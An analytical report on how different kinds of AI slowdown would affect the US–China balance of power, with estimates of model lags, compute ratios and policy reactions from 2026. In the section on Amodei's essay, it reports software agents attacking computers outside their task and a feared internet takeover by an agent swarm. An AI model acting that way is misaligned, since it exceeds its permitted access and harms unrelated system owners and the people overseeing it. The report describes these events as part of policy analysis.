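# How a slower AI transition would change the balance of power between authoritarian and democratic states

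## The question, the states involved and the kinds of slowdown

Artificial intelligence (AI) can change how strong states are relative to one another. It affects what armies can do, how fast economies grow and how closely governments can watch their own populations, and states gain from it at different times and to different degrees. Proposals to develop AI more slowly therefore affect foreign policy as well as safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first responses from Washington and Beijing dealt more with the rivalry between the two countries than with safety.

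The usual argument for slowing AI development is that safety work needs time. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wrote before a US-Chinese summit that controlling AI requires more time, rather than more chips, energy or capital, and that the two governments could create that time together. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, acknowledges in an essay that some people worry more about lasting Chinese technological dominance because they think the risk of losing control of AI is small. A slowdown may affect both dangers. One that lowers the chance of an accident is worth less than its safety benefit alone suggests if it also leaves authoritarian states stronger than they would otherwise have been, and worth more if it leaves them weaker. The question is which effect a slowdown would have, and roughly how large it would be, over the whole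 AI transition, the period from today's systems to AI that does most cognitive work better than people.

Power means the ability to coerce other states, to resist coercion by them, and to set rules that they follow. A single AI model can help with more than one of these. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. That access would have been a means of coercion. The same model can also help states resist coercion: the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security faults in one month than in the whole of 2025. Setting rules does not require threats. If poorer countries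 come to rely on cheap Chinese models in data centres that Huawei and Alibaba supply, as Anthropic fears, the Chinese leadership gains influence over those markets.

The country with the best model is not necessarily the most powerful. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that a high benchmark score is not enough to produce drones, because somebody still has to source the minerals, make the parts, supply the energy and move the equipment to where the fighting is. He wants anyone who speaks of a lead to specify the capability, how long the advantage will last and whether the other side can counter it, which seems fair. For models, a lead in the narrow sense is the number of months the second side takes to reach a capability the first already has. A slowdown affects that number first, and the minerals and factories only indirectly.

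### The states on each side

A state is democratic if the law binds its rulers and voters can remove them in free elections, and authoritarian otherwise. The comparison is mostly between the United States and China. A speaker at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, called China the only country with the military, economic, diplomatic and technological means to displace the United States as the world's most influential country. Anthropic says China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build frontier models, the most capable models that exist at a given time.

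Other states matter because they own something the two rivals need, most clearly compute, the processing power of the chips that train and run AI. Anthropic credits the American advantage in compute to companies across Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States. The Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, using German and Japanese parts, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. Europe and Japan therefore have more influence on the balance of power than their own AI models would suggest. Britain's position is weaker. Aspen Digital describes it as a middle power that relies on both China and the United States for new technology but has great power to convene other governments. India is a democracy, has more people than any other country and hosted the global AI summit in February 2026, but it has no alliance with the United States and has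 long bought weapons from Russia.

Russia has no frontier AI developer, but it has a nuclear arsenal about as large as America's and years of practice with drones in Ukraine. Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* notes that less technologically advanced nations can easily adapt new AI tools to the battlefield, so a state need not build a frontier model to gain from one. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have the money and the land with a power supply that data centres need. They are authoritarian, since their rulers face no free elections, but they host American forces and buy American chips. Whether their data centres count for or against the democracies therefore depends on whether compute is tallied by alliance or by type of government. A tally by location could also miss compute that Chinese companies use abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance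 train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

More fundamentally, the sorting is imperfect because democracy is a matter of degree and can change. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* pointed out that Anthropic, despite its warnings about autocracy, had an American defence contract worth up to $200 million, and that its partner Palantir supplied the US immigration service with tools to track down migrants. A gain for the democratic side is worth having to the extent that its members remain democracies during the transition. Kumari (2026), writing from New Delhi in *AI slow down*, says that countries outside the contest may end up working within systems shaped by decisions they did not make.

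### Three kinds of slowdown

In a one-country slowdown, one state slows its AI developers while all others continue. The usual candidate is the United States, but China could also slow down, which would have the opposite effect on the balance. If the United States leads China by seven months and an American law delays every new capability by six, the lead shrinks to one month, provided Chinese laboratories keep up their old speed. They may not be able to, because part of their progress comes from fast following, which means learning from the leader's work, copying it or buying access to it, and a slower leader gives them less to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind and argues on these grounds that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. An American slowdown would probably also send some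 customers and researchers to companies in allied democracies, and to that extent it would weaken the United States more than it weakened the democracies as a group.

In a democratic slowdown, the democracies with frontier developers slow down together while authoritarian states continue. This removes the incentive to move from a slow democracy to a faster one. Since nearly all the democracies' frontier developers are American, a democratic slowdown would at present affect the lead over China about as much as an American slowdown alone. The differences are mostly legal and industrial. Competition law can prevent companies from agreeing to hold back, and according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for safety-related cooperation. Allied governments also control much of the world's chipmaking equipment and can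 use that control to slow China. In the passage that Bauschard discusses, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead.

In a joint slowdown, democratic and authoritarian states slow AI development under agreed terms. If both sides halve their speed, the capability gap between them stays the same, but the trailing side needs twice as long to cover it, so a seven-month lead becomes a fourteen-month one. Because the leader keeps its advantage for longer, the trailing state has a reason to ask for something in return. A state could also cheat by pretending to slow down while advancing at full speed, and so gain on a rival that kept to the terms. Kumari reports that Amodei would accept an agreement only if it came with strong verification or was narrow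 enough that a breach would not bring an existential military advantage.

### Calendar trends and AI-driven shifts

Relative power also changes for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as aging populations and the opening of new shipyards and power stations. These changes are calendar trends, which continue over the years regardless of AI progress. An AI-driven shift is a change in relative power caused by AI progress, for instance when one side's models can break into networks that the other side cannot defend. A slowdown puts more years between steps of AI progress, so calendar trends move the balance further from one step to the next.

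If a rival's industrial capacity grows by 2% a year relative to one's own, the rival gains about 6% over a three-year transition (1.02³ ≈ 1.06) and about 22% over a ten-year one (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). If nothing else changes, the rival's relative capacity is therefore about 15% higher at the end of the ten-year transition than at the end of the three-year one.

Something else usually will change, and a small formula helps to keep the parts separate. Let R be the rival's strength relative to one's own at the start, g its yearly gain from calendar trends, T the length of the transition in years, and A the factor by which AI itself multiplies the ratio. The ratio at the end is then

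R × (1 + g)^T × A.

A slowdown raises T. It changes A only if it alters who gets important capabilities first or who uses them better, which depends on the kind of slowdown. When T is small, the result is close to R × A, so the starting balance matters more in a fast transition. How much the calendar trends matter depends on the size of A. If AI doubles or halves a rival's relative strength, a 15% difference from those trends is a modest correction. If AI changes it by only a tenth, seven extra years of factory building matter more than AI. The formula is crude because it treats g as constant and independent of AI. Robots, for example, could make up for missing workers and so change the effect of ageing.

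Electricity supply is one example. When President Trump signed a law in December 2026 to speed up permits for energy projects, he said that China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years and the United States only one, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The count is Trump's own. At those rates, China would add about 8 plants and the United States one during a three-year transition. Over ten years, China would add 27 or 28 and the United States two or three. But the law was meant to change the American rate, and governments can change many calendar trends if they have the time.

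Not all the trends favour China. Its population is shrinking, though Japan and much of Europe are ageing as well. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Kumari reports that Amodei expects export controls and better security to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. A ten-year transition would last well beyond that period, into years when China may have learned to make the machines it lacks.

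### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic had argued that democracies should lead in AI long before its chief executive asked for a slower pace. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the company listed keeping democracies in the lead as one of the subjects that deserved more urgency. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

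The policy paper of May 2026 turned this into two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules. In the second, the United States has not acted. Chinese models are a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and its cheap systems spread abroad. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution around the world, and resilience, meaning political stability through the economic change. It ranks intelligence first but concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them better.

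*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the contest differently, into five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and a "race to the bottom". In its assessment, the United States may have a narrow lead in the race to innovate but is in a far more precarious position in the other four. If that is right, a lead of 12 to 24 months in models would be worth less than Anthropic's first scenario implies.

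The May paper argues that a close race makes caution harder, which is relevant to a slowdown even though the paper does not propose one. Companies with a rival just behind them release products sooner and skip safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate. On this view, a comfortable lead gives the leader time to work on safety.

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) later reported supporting figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that about 80%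 of the acceleration could come from the use of AI in research. The second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access so they can verify its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose to halt training. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

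That figure is hard to reconcile with his own limit on how far democracies can slow. If they can give up only the lead they have, and that lead is six or seven months, then a year or two is too long. It does, however, almost exactly match the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped in May to secure through tighter controls. The September proposal therefore seems to depend on the May programme succeeding first, and even then a two-year delay would use up the whole lead and leave the two sides level. Otherwise, China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it has less to copy.

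The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* similarly objects that the essay recommends that the United States slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims can be compatible, because a government can slow its rival's developers more than its own. The newspaper's better point comes from a game-theory model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In it, two players decide whether to race based on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one of the four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints, which is what people fear from a democratic slowdown. In the model, that outcome ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut.

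Anthropic has a financial interest in slowing its competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed rules for the industry. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back Chinese competitors that sell cheaper models. American firms have profited before from describing AI as a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea and mentions contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir. Anthropic's financial interest doesn't make its argument false, and the company has accepted some costs, such as refusing customers under majority Chinese ownership. But that interest is a reason to prefer other people's estimates of the lead where they exist.

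Trump refused the day after the essay appeared. He played down calls for his administration to slow AI, said that the United States was ahead of China and added that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The New Indian Express reports that he also called fear of AI a "hoax", and that his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In the formula above, Trump and Bessent take A to be enormous, and anyone who does so will think almost no safety benefit is large enough to justify losing ground.

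Beijing objected to the terms more than to the idea of governing AI. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and the ministry called for "open and inclusive" development, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The state-run *Global Times* described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Yet the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, described the difficulty from Beijing's perspective: if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to compute, what would that cooperation look like?

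Positions had changed little by early December. The two governments had set up a hotline for AI incidents. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he again called for both talks with China and firm export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei backs. Congress may be receptive to such bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats won both chambers in November and that members of both parties were pressing for stricter chip controls. Trump continued to defend building data centres as a way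 to keep the United States in the lead.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% on the news. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer absurdly small, like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog beside a precipice. The delay affects the balance with China very little, because six weeks is much shorter than a lead of six or seven months. As long as Anthropic's American competitors are free to carry on, one company's delay does not yet amount even to a one-country slowdown.

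## Measuring how far apart the two sides are in AI

The lead of six or seven months is one estimate, and others run from under two months to nearly a year. Figures for the American advantage in compute vary even more, from 5:1 to around 100:1. The figures differ mostly because people measure different things, so anyone judging a slowdown has to know which figure is relevant to the argument.

### The lead in months

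A single test is a poor guide to how far one side leads in AI. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compares American models with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. Kimi K3 beat every American model at building web pages but did worse on research-level mathematics than an OpenAI model seven months older.

Researchers therefore combine many tests into an index. Most accounts of the lead rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index assumes that each model has one underlying level of capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which is large if scores rise sharply with capability. The model's expected score on the test is then

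1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

Epoch AI estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test together from published scores, so it can compare models that have not taken the same tests. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on that test. The units are arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

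Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day as the time since an American model first beat the best Chinese score, counting differences of up to one point as ties. On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was about 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in mid-April, so the lag was seven and a half months. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest early in that period, and no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024.

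Accounts from late 2026 give nearly the same figure for the gap. ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, puts it at six and a half. The figures are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's average.

Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers. The lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so this is close to a second measurement of the same gap. It is smaller mainly because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model's best-estimate score must instead be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months. The gap in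 scores averaged 8 points, which is just under seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The four-month figure is therefore weak evidence that China nearly halved the gap.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap in cyber skills alone. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. This narrowing is harder to attribute to differences in method, because AISI measured both periods. It also fits ChinaTalk's view that Chinese developers are closest to the frontier in coding, where they appear to have copied most. Hacking is one of the more direct ways a model gives a state power, so the cyber lag may matter more to the balance of power than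 the general lag.

All these figures date a model by its release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months beforehand. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and selected partners had access on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, a model with nearly the same estimated score, on 9 June. The lag of a Chinese model that matched them would be three and a half months longer if measured from the February date instead of the June one. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, on the grounds that Chinese companies tend to release models quickly, which gives a lead of eight or nine months. The size of the correction is a personal judgement, but its direction seems right. The earliest date is the relevant one for the balance of power, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next.

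Training for the tests probably also makes Chinese models look better than they are. Epoch notes that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising the public scores. Companies also choose which results to publish. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, but the list contained no cyber tests, no tests of long documents and little serious mathematics. Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, put Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind. On the Epoch index, scaling01's preliminary score for the same model implies a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Early impressions can be even more misleading. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported excitement in Silicon Valley that GLM-5.2 seemed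 to match Opus 4.8, then only a few weeks old.

Another difficulty is that these lags measure how long ago the American frontier was where China is now, whereas a government considering a slowdown needs to know how long China will take to reach the present American frontier. The two are equal if the gap is steady, but the second is longer if the United States is pulling away. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release to partners, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That forecast depends on an estimated score for Mythos and on the trends continuing, so it deserves less weight than the measured lags, but it suggests that China could take longer than six or seven months to catch up.

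Six to seven months still looks like the best estimate of the gap between released models, and eight or nine is reasonable for models inside the laboratories. An error of two or three months either way would not be surprising. The amount of progress made in a month also varies. A seven-month lead equals about 8 points on Epoch's index at the recent rate, and would equal about 16 if progress became twice as fast.

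### Compute

The lowest commonly cited ratio of US to Chinese AI computing capacity, 5 to 1, follows from the claim that the United States holds roughly 75% of the world's capacity and China 15%. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for talks on AI safety, makes this claim in *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times. He names no source and does not explain whether he assigns capacity to countries by owner or by location. His wording suggests he counts all the chips installed in each country, whoever uses them.

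The 16 to 1 ratio, an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is narrower in scope. According to ChinaTalk, it compares the compute available to the top American AI companies with the compute available to Chinese ones, including what they rent abroad. 80,000 Hours instead gives 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries as a whole. Both 5 to 1 and 16 to 1 could be correct if much of China's installed capacity is in machines that its leading AI developers do not use.

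Anthropic cites a study that forecasts an American advantage of about 11 to 1 over China's entire AI sector if Washington restricts Chinese access further. Comparing this forecast directly with the 16 to 1 ratio would wrongly suggest that tighter restrictions help China.

Yearly production gives much larger ratios. Anthropic quotes figures from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that put Huawei's production at 4% of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures are from McGuire's aggressive case, in which Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its share of Nvidia's processing power is under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027. Anthropic does not mention that it used the case more favourable to Huawei.

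A newer estimate from Epoch AI supports the 4% figure. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at slightly under 4% of Nvidia. The share reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty. Epoch also thinks Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, the number McGuire had chosen as an aggressive assumption. Huawei has produced more than most analysts expected, but this makes little difference to the ratio because each Nvidia chip is about seven times as powerful, judging by its specifications.

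Huawei may not be able to sustain even that share. AI chips need very fast memory, and only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use fast memory from Chinese factories. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, or on a slower substitute, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made fast memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China does somewhat better if output is measured by how fast the chips can read from memory, which often limits how fast they run a finished model. By that measure, Huawei's share using domestic memory rises from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

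Other production figures differ because they compare different sets of companies. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei's production will be about 1% to 2% of the United States' in 2026. Based on the underlying numbers, American production would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's, with the American total including other companies besides Nvidia. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a figure of less than 1%, but it compares only Huawei's newest chips with the output of all its American competitors. The 50 to 1 ratio in 80,000 Hours also compares production.

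These production ratios don't measure how much compute China has, because China gets so much of it from abroad. According to IDC figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, companies delivered about 4 million AI chips in China in 2025, 1.65 million of them Chinese. Those figures don't account for how powerful each chip is. Measured by processing power, 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, through legal purchases, smuggling and, above all, renting. If Chinese chips provide only a third, China's total is three times what its own factories supply, and a production ratio of 25 to 1 shrinks to roughly 8 to 1. This calculation is crude, since it mixes one year's output with the installed total and treats Huawei as the whole Chinese industry. But it shows how a ratio of 25 to 1 in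 production can be compatible with 5 to 1 or 16 to 1 in use.

Who reaches the next capability first depends most on the compute available to leading developers. McGuire writes that the compute for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage amounts to nearly two years of growth (log 16 / log 4.2 ≈ 1.9). IFP converts the same advantage into a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has risen with compute. Its figure is probably shorter because better algorithms let both sides do more each year with the same chips. The measured lead is about half IFP's figure, largely because Chinese developers copy American models.

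Production matters more the longer the AI transition lasts, because old chips wear out or become obsolete and the installed total increasingly depends on what each side has recently made or bought. If China had to rely on its own factories, the ratio would move from 16 to 1 towards 25 to 1 or beyond. American cloud companies also invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, according to McGuire, and Goldman Sachs projects that this will rise to nine times by 2027. The gap in production could narrow late in the decade. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as much if its output stayed flat after 2028, a much smaller ratio than today's.

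### Chips on the territory of other states

Some American chips are in authoritarian states, so counting chips by owner gives a different result from counting them by location. McGuire mentions 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025, with as much processing power as half the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. If each is about as powerful as Nvidia's average chip of 2026, together they equal roughly 140,000 H100s. That is 0.6% of Nvidia's output in 2026 but about 15% of Huawei's. Counting a cluster of that size as authoritarian instead of democratic therefore noticeably raises the authoritarian total but barely lowers the democratic one.

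Which side these chips should be counted on depends partly on what one is worried about. An American company that runs a data centre in the Gulf chooses its customers and is bound by American law, so in peacetime it makes sense to count its chips as American. But the host government controls the land, the electricity and the police, and could seize the building in a serious crisis. It would probably get a few useful years from the chips before the lack of spare parts and new models from the manufacturer left it behind. Someone planning for a long confrontation should therefore not count them as securely American. Chips that an American company has sold outright to an Emirati buyer are even less secure.

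A count by location misses Chinese compute in South-East Asia and elsewhere. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway and that Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, though most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it back to China. IFP's 16 to 1 ratio includes rented chips, so it accounts for such cases better than a count by location does.

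### Researchers, electricity and data

China is much stronger in the other things that AI development needs, and American officials often cite these strengths as reasons not to slow down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, disputes this reasoning in an essay for ChinaTalk. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should extend its lead so that it could slow down comfortably, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough. She infers from American policy that the unspoken answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks the problem is more psychological than technical, and that unless Americans deal with their fear of losing to China, the need to get ahead first will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

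In her view, people who believe China is catching up often mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. For example, well-known Chinese scientists have returned home from America, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

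Electricity is another measure. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Qian points out that power is no use for AI without chips to run on it. She also notes that China has less electricity per person, but this is a weaker argument, because a data centre depends on the power available at its site, not on the national average per person. Her point about chips is enough by itself, because cheap power lets China run inefficient chips but doesn't supply the advanced ones it lacks.

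Qian disputes the common assumption that a large surveillance state must have more data for AI. She argues that companies on both sides begin by training on largely the same internet, where Chinese makes up about 1.1% of the content, and that Chinese platforms have little incentive to share data with each other. Progress now depends more on the later stage of training, which uses specialised tasks and examples. She cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this stage's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 5% in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55% by late 2026. Raw surveillance records are little help at this stage, and Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data.

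The best objection to this is compatible with most of it, but concerns a longer period. McGuire writes that the American edge rests on compute alone and that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He may be too generous to China on some of these, but if he is even partly right, China has strengths that it cannot fully use until it has enough chips. Qian's claim is about the period of a deliberate delay, and over some months she is probably right. Over a ten-year transition, China could train more researchers and perhaps make far better chips, which would let it use its extra electricity. Her figure for researchers also tracks only people who were already in America in 2019, so it leaves out recent graduates who never left China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according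 to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work.

Anthropic has called for a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it based that figure on what it thinks better policy could secure, rather than on the length of any proposed delay. A government could answer Qian's question by adding a margin for measurement error to the length of the delay. With a three-month margin, a six-month delay would require a lead of nine months, about what the United States has if one counts unreleased models. Amodei's "extra year or two" would require 15 to 27 months. This estimate is cautious, since it assumes that China would progress just as fast with less to copy.

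The table sets out the main estimates. The lags are those of Chinese or open-weight models behind the American or closed frontier.

| Measure | Value | Date | Source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best Chinese model on a general index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Unreleased models; progress in 2026 |
| Same lag, later account | 6 to 7 months; 8 to 9 with unreleased models | Late 2026 | ChinaTalk | Firm evidence for the extra two months |
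| Lag of Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | July 2026 | scaling01 | Unreleased models; model size and running cost |
| Time for China to match Mythos Preview | About 11 months (range 9 to 14) | Forecast of July 2026 | scaling01 | Any change in the trends |
| Lag of open-weight models | 4 months; 6 on a stricter test | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Closed Chinese models; training for public tests |
| Lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | 2026 | AISI | All other skills |
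| Installed compute, United States to China | 5 to 1 | September 2026 | The Korea Times | Its own source; who uses the chips |
| Compute available to leading developers | 16 to 1 | 2026 | IFP, through ChinaTalk | Compute in the rest of each economy |
| Huawei's yearly output as a share of Nvidia's | Under 4% | 2026 | Epoch AI | Imported and rented chips; other chipmakers |
| Same share, aggressive case | 4%, then 2% | 2026 and 2027 | McGuire | Imported and rented chips; other chipmakers |
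| Huawei's yearly output as a share of American output | 1% to 2% | 2026 | IFP, through the Hudson Institute | Imported and rented chips; other Chinese chipmakers |

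## What a slowdown does to the gap

When the leader in AI slows down and the follower does not, the lead shrinks in proportion to the difference between their speeds. Let the normal pace of progress be 1, so that a developer at pace 1 makes one month of normal progress every month. Then

lead after t months = starting lead + (leader's pace − follower's pace) × t.

Suppose the United States starts 6.5 months ahead and runs at half pace for a year. If China keeps its full pace, the lead falls to 6.5 + (0.5 − 1) × 12 = 0.5 months. If China slows to three-quarters pace because it has less to copy, the lead falls only to 3.5 months. If the slowdown continued, the lead would be gone after 13 months in the first case and 26 in the second. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has observed either country's pace during a slowdown.

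The equation measures the lead in months of normal progress. At 0.75 times the normal pace, China would need 3.5 / 0.75 ≈ 4.7 calendar months to cover the remaining distance, so the lead in calendar time is a little longer than the equation's 3.5 months.

The argument about a one-country or democratic slowdown is therefore almost entirely about the follower's pace. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say that people should ask what the gap would look like during a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as tools. Some of these sources would dry up if American developers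 slowed down, but smuggled chips would work as well as before.

### The ChinaTalk analysis

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis is the most detailed attempt to estimate the follower's pace. It estimates how far behind China is and how far behind it would be without American work to follow, then applies those estimates to two kinds of American restriction.

ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not fast-follow. It starts with Epoch AI's average of seven months for the present gap and adds 6.5 months for the effect of following. The 6.5 months come from IFP, which estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should be worth 13 months and that distillation recovers half of that. ChinaTalk's own reasoning implies that the total is too low. It leaves out the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models, which would bring it above 15, and ChinaTalk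 thinks fast following is worth somewhat more than distillation alone.

In the first kind of restriction, the government limits what developers put into their models, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would give up a good part of its lead, but probably not all. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so developers who give up a large share of their chips lose less ground than one might expect. As a rough calculation from IFP's figures, if a 16-fold difference in compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. American developers who gave up half their compute would therefore end up about 3.25 months further back, and those who gave up three quarters would end up about 6.5 months further back. This doesn't account for what China would lose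 by having less to copy. The effect of limiting automated research is harder to convert into months because estimates of how much automation speeds up research vary widely.

By the same conversion, ordinary safety rules would delay a developer very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main American AI safety bills would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. Having 2% less compute sets a developer back by about three days.

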